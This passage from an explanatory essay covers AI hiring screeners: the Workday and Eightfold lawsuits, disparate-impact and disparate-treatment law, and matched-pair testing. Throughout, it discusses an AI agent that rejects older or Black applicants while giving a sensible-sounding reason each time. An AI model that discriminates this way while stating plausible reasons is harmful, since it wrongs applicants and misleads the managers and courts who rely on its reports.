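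Two American lawsuits also show how much the evidence can differ. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that he said used its screening tools. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In 2024, a federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as an agent of those employers. In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

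The age claim alleges disparate impact, so the important evidence is how applicants of different ages fared and whether Workday's tools caused any difference. Good reasons for each rejection wouldn't settle that, because a tool could give a sensible reason every time and still reject older applicants far more often.

The case against Eightfold is about access to information. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the company in California, alleging that it compiles reports on applicants and that these count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to notice, a copy of the report and a chance to dispute errors. This could help someone whose file contained the wrong work history, even if the software had no bias.

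Stated reasons can matter more in a case about disparate treatment. The employer usually gives a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to show that it is a pretext. If the agent wrote that it preferred a man, its reasons would be powerful evidence against the company. If it cited forecasting instead, the accountant could ask for reruns of her file with other colleges listed. A large and consistent difference in the results would cast doubt on the stated reason. This evidence would concern her own application, unlike the statistics that the Supreme Court rejected in *McCleskey*. If the college made no difference, the company could use the reruns in its defense.

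### Who needs reasons and who needs tests

Applicants gain more from reasons alone than reviewers or courts do, because they can correct false statements about themselves. The company should send the accountant her ratings and the lines behind them even where the law doesn't require it. If she alleges discrimination, the company should run her file through the evaluator again and give her the results.

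Managers need test results alongside the reasons. Next to each rating, the company could show them what its latest matched-pair test found, such as "Naming a historically Black college lowers this rating by 0.3 points on average." The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that this could work better than an explanation or a general warning about bias, but the company should measure whether its managers' decisions become fairer. Fixing the agent would be safer than relying on managers to correct for its bias.

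Courts and regulators can use the agent's reasons to find out what the company says it did and to catch reasons that are openly improper. To decide whether the agent discriminated, they need pass rates, matched-pair tests and a preserved copy of the system that they can rerun.
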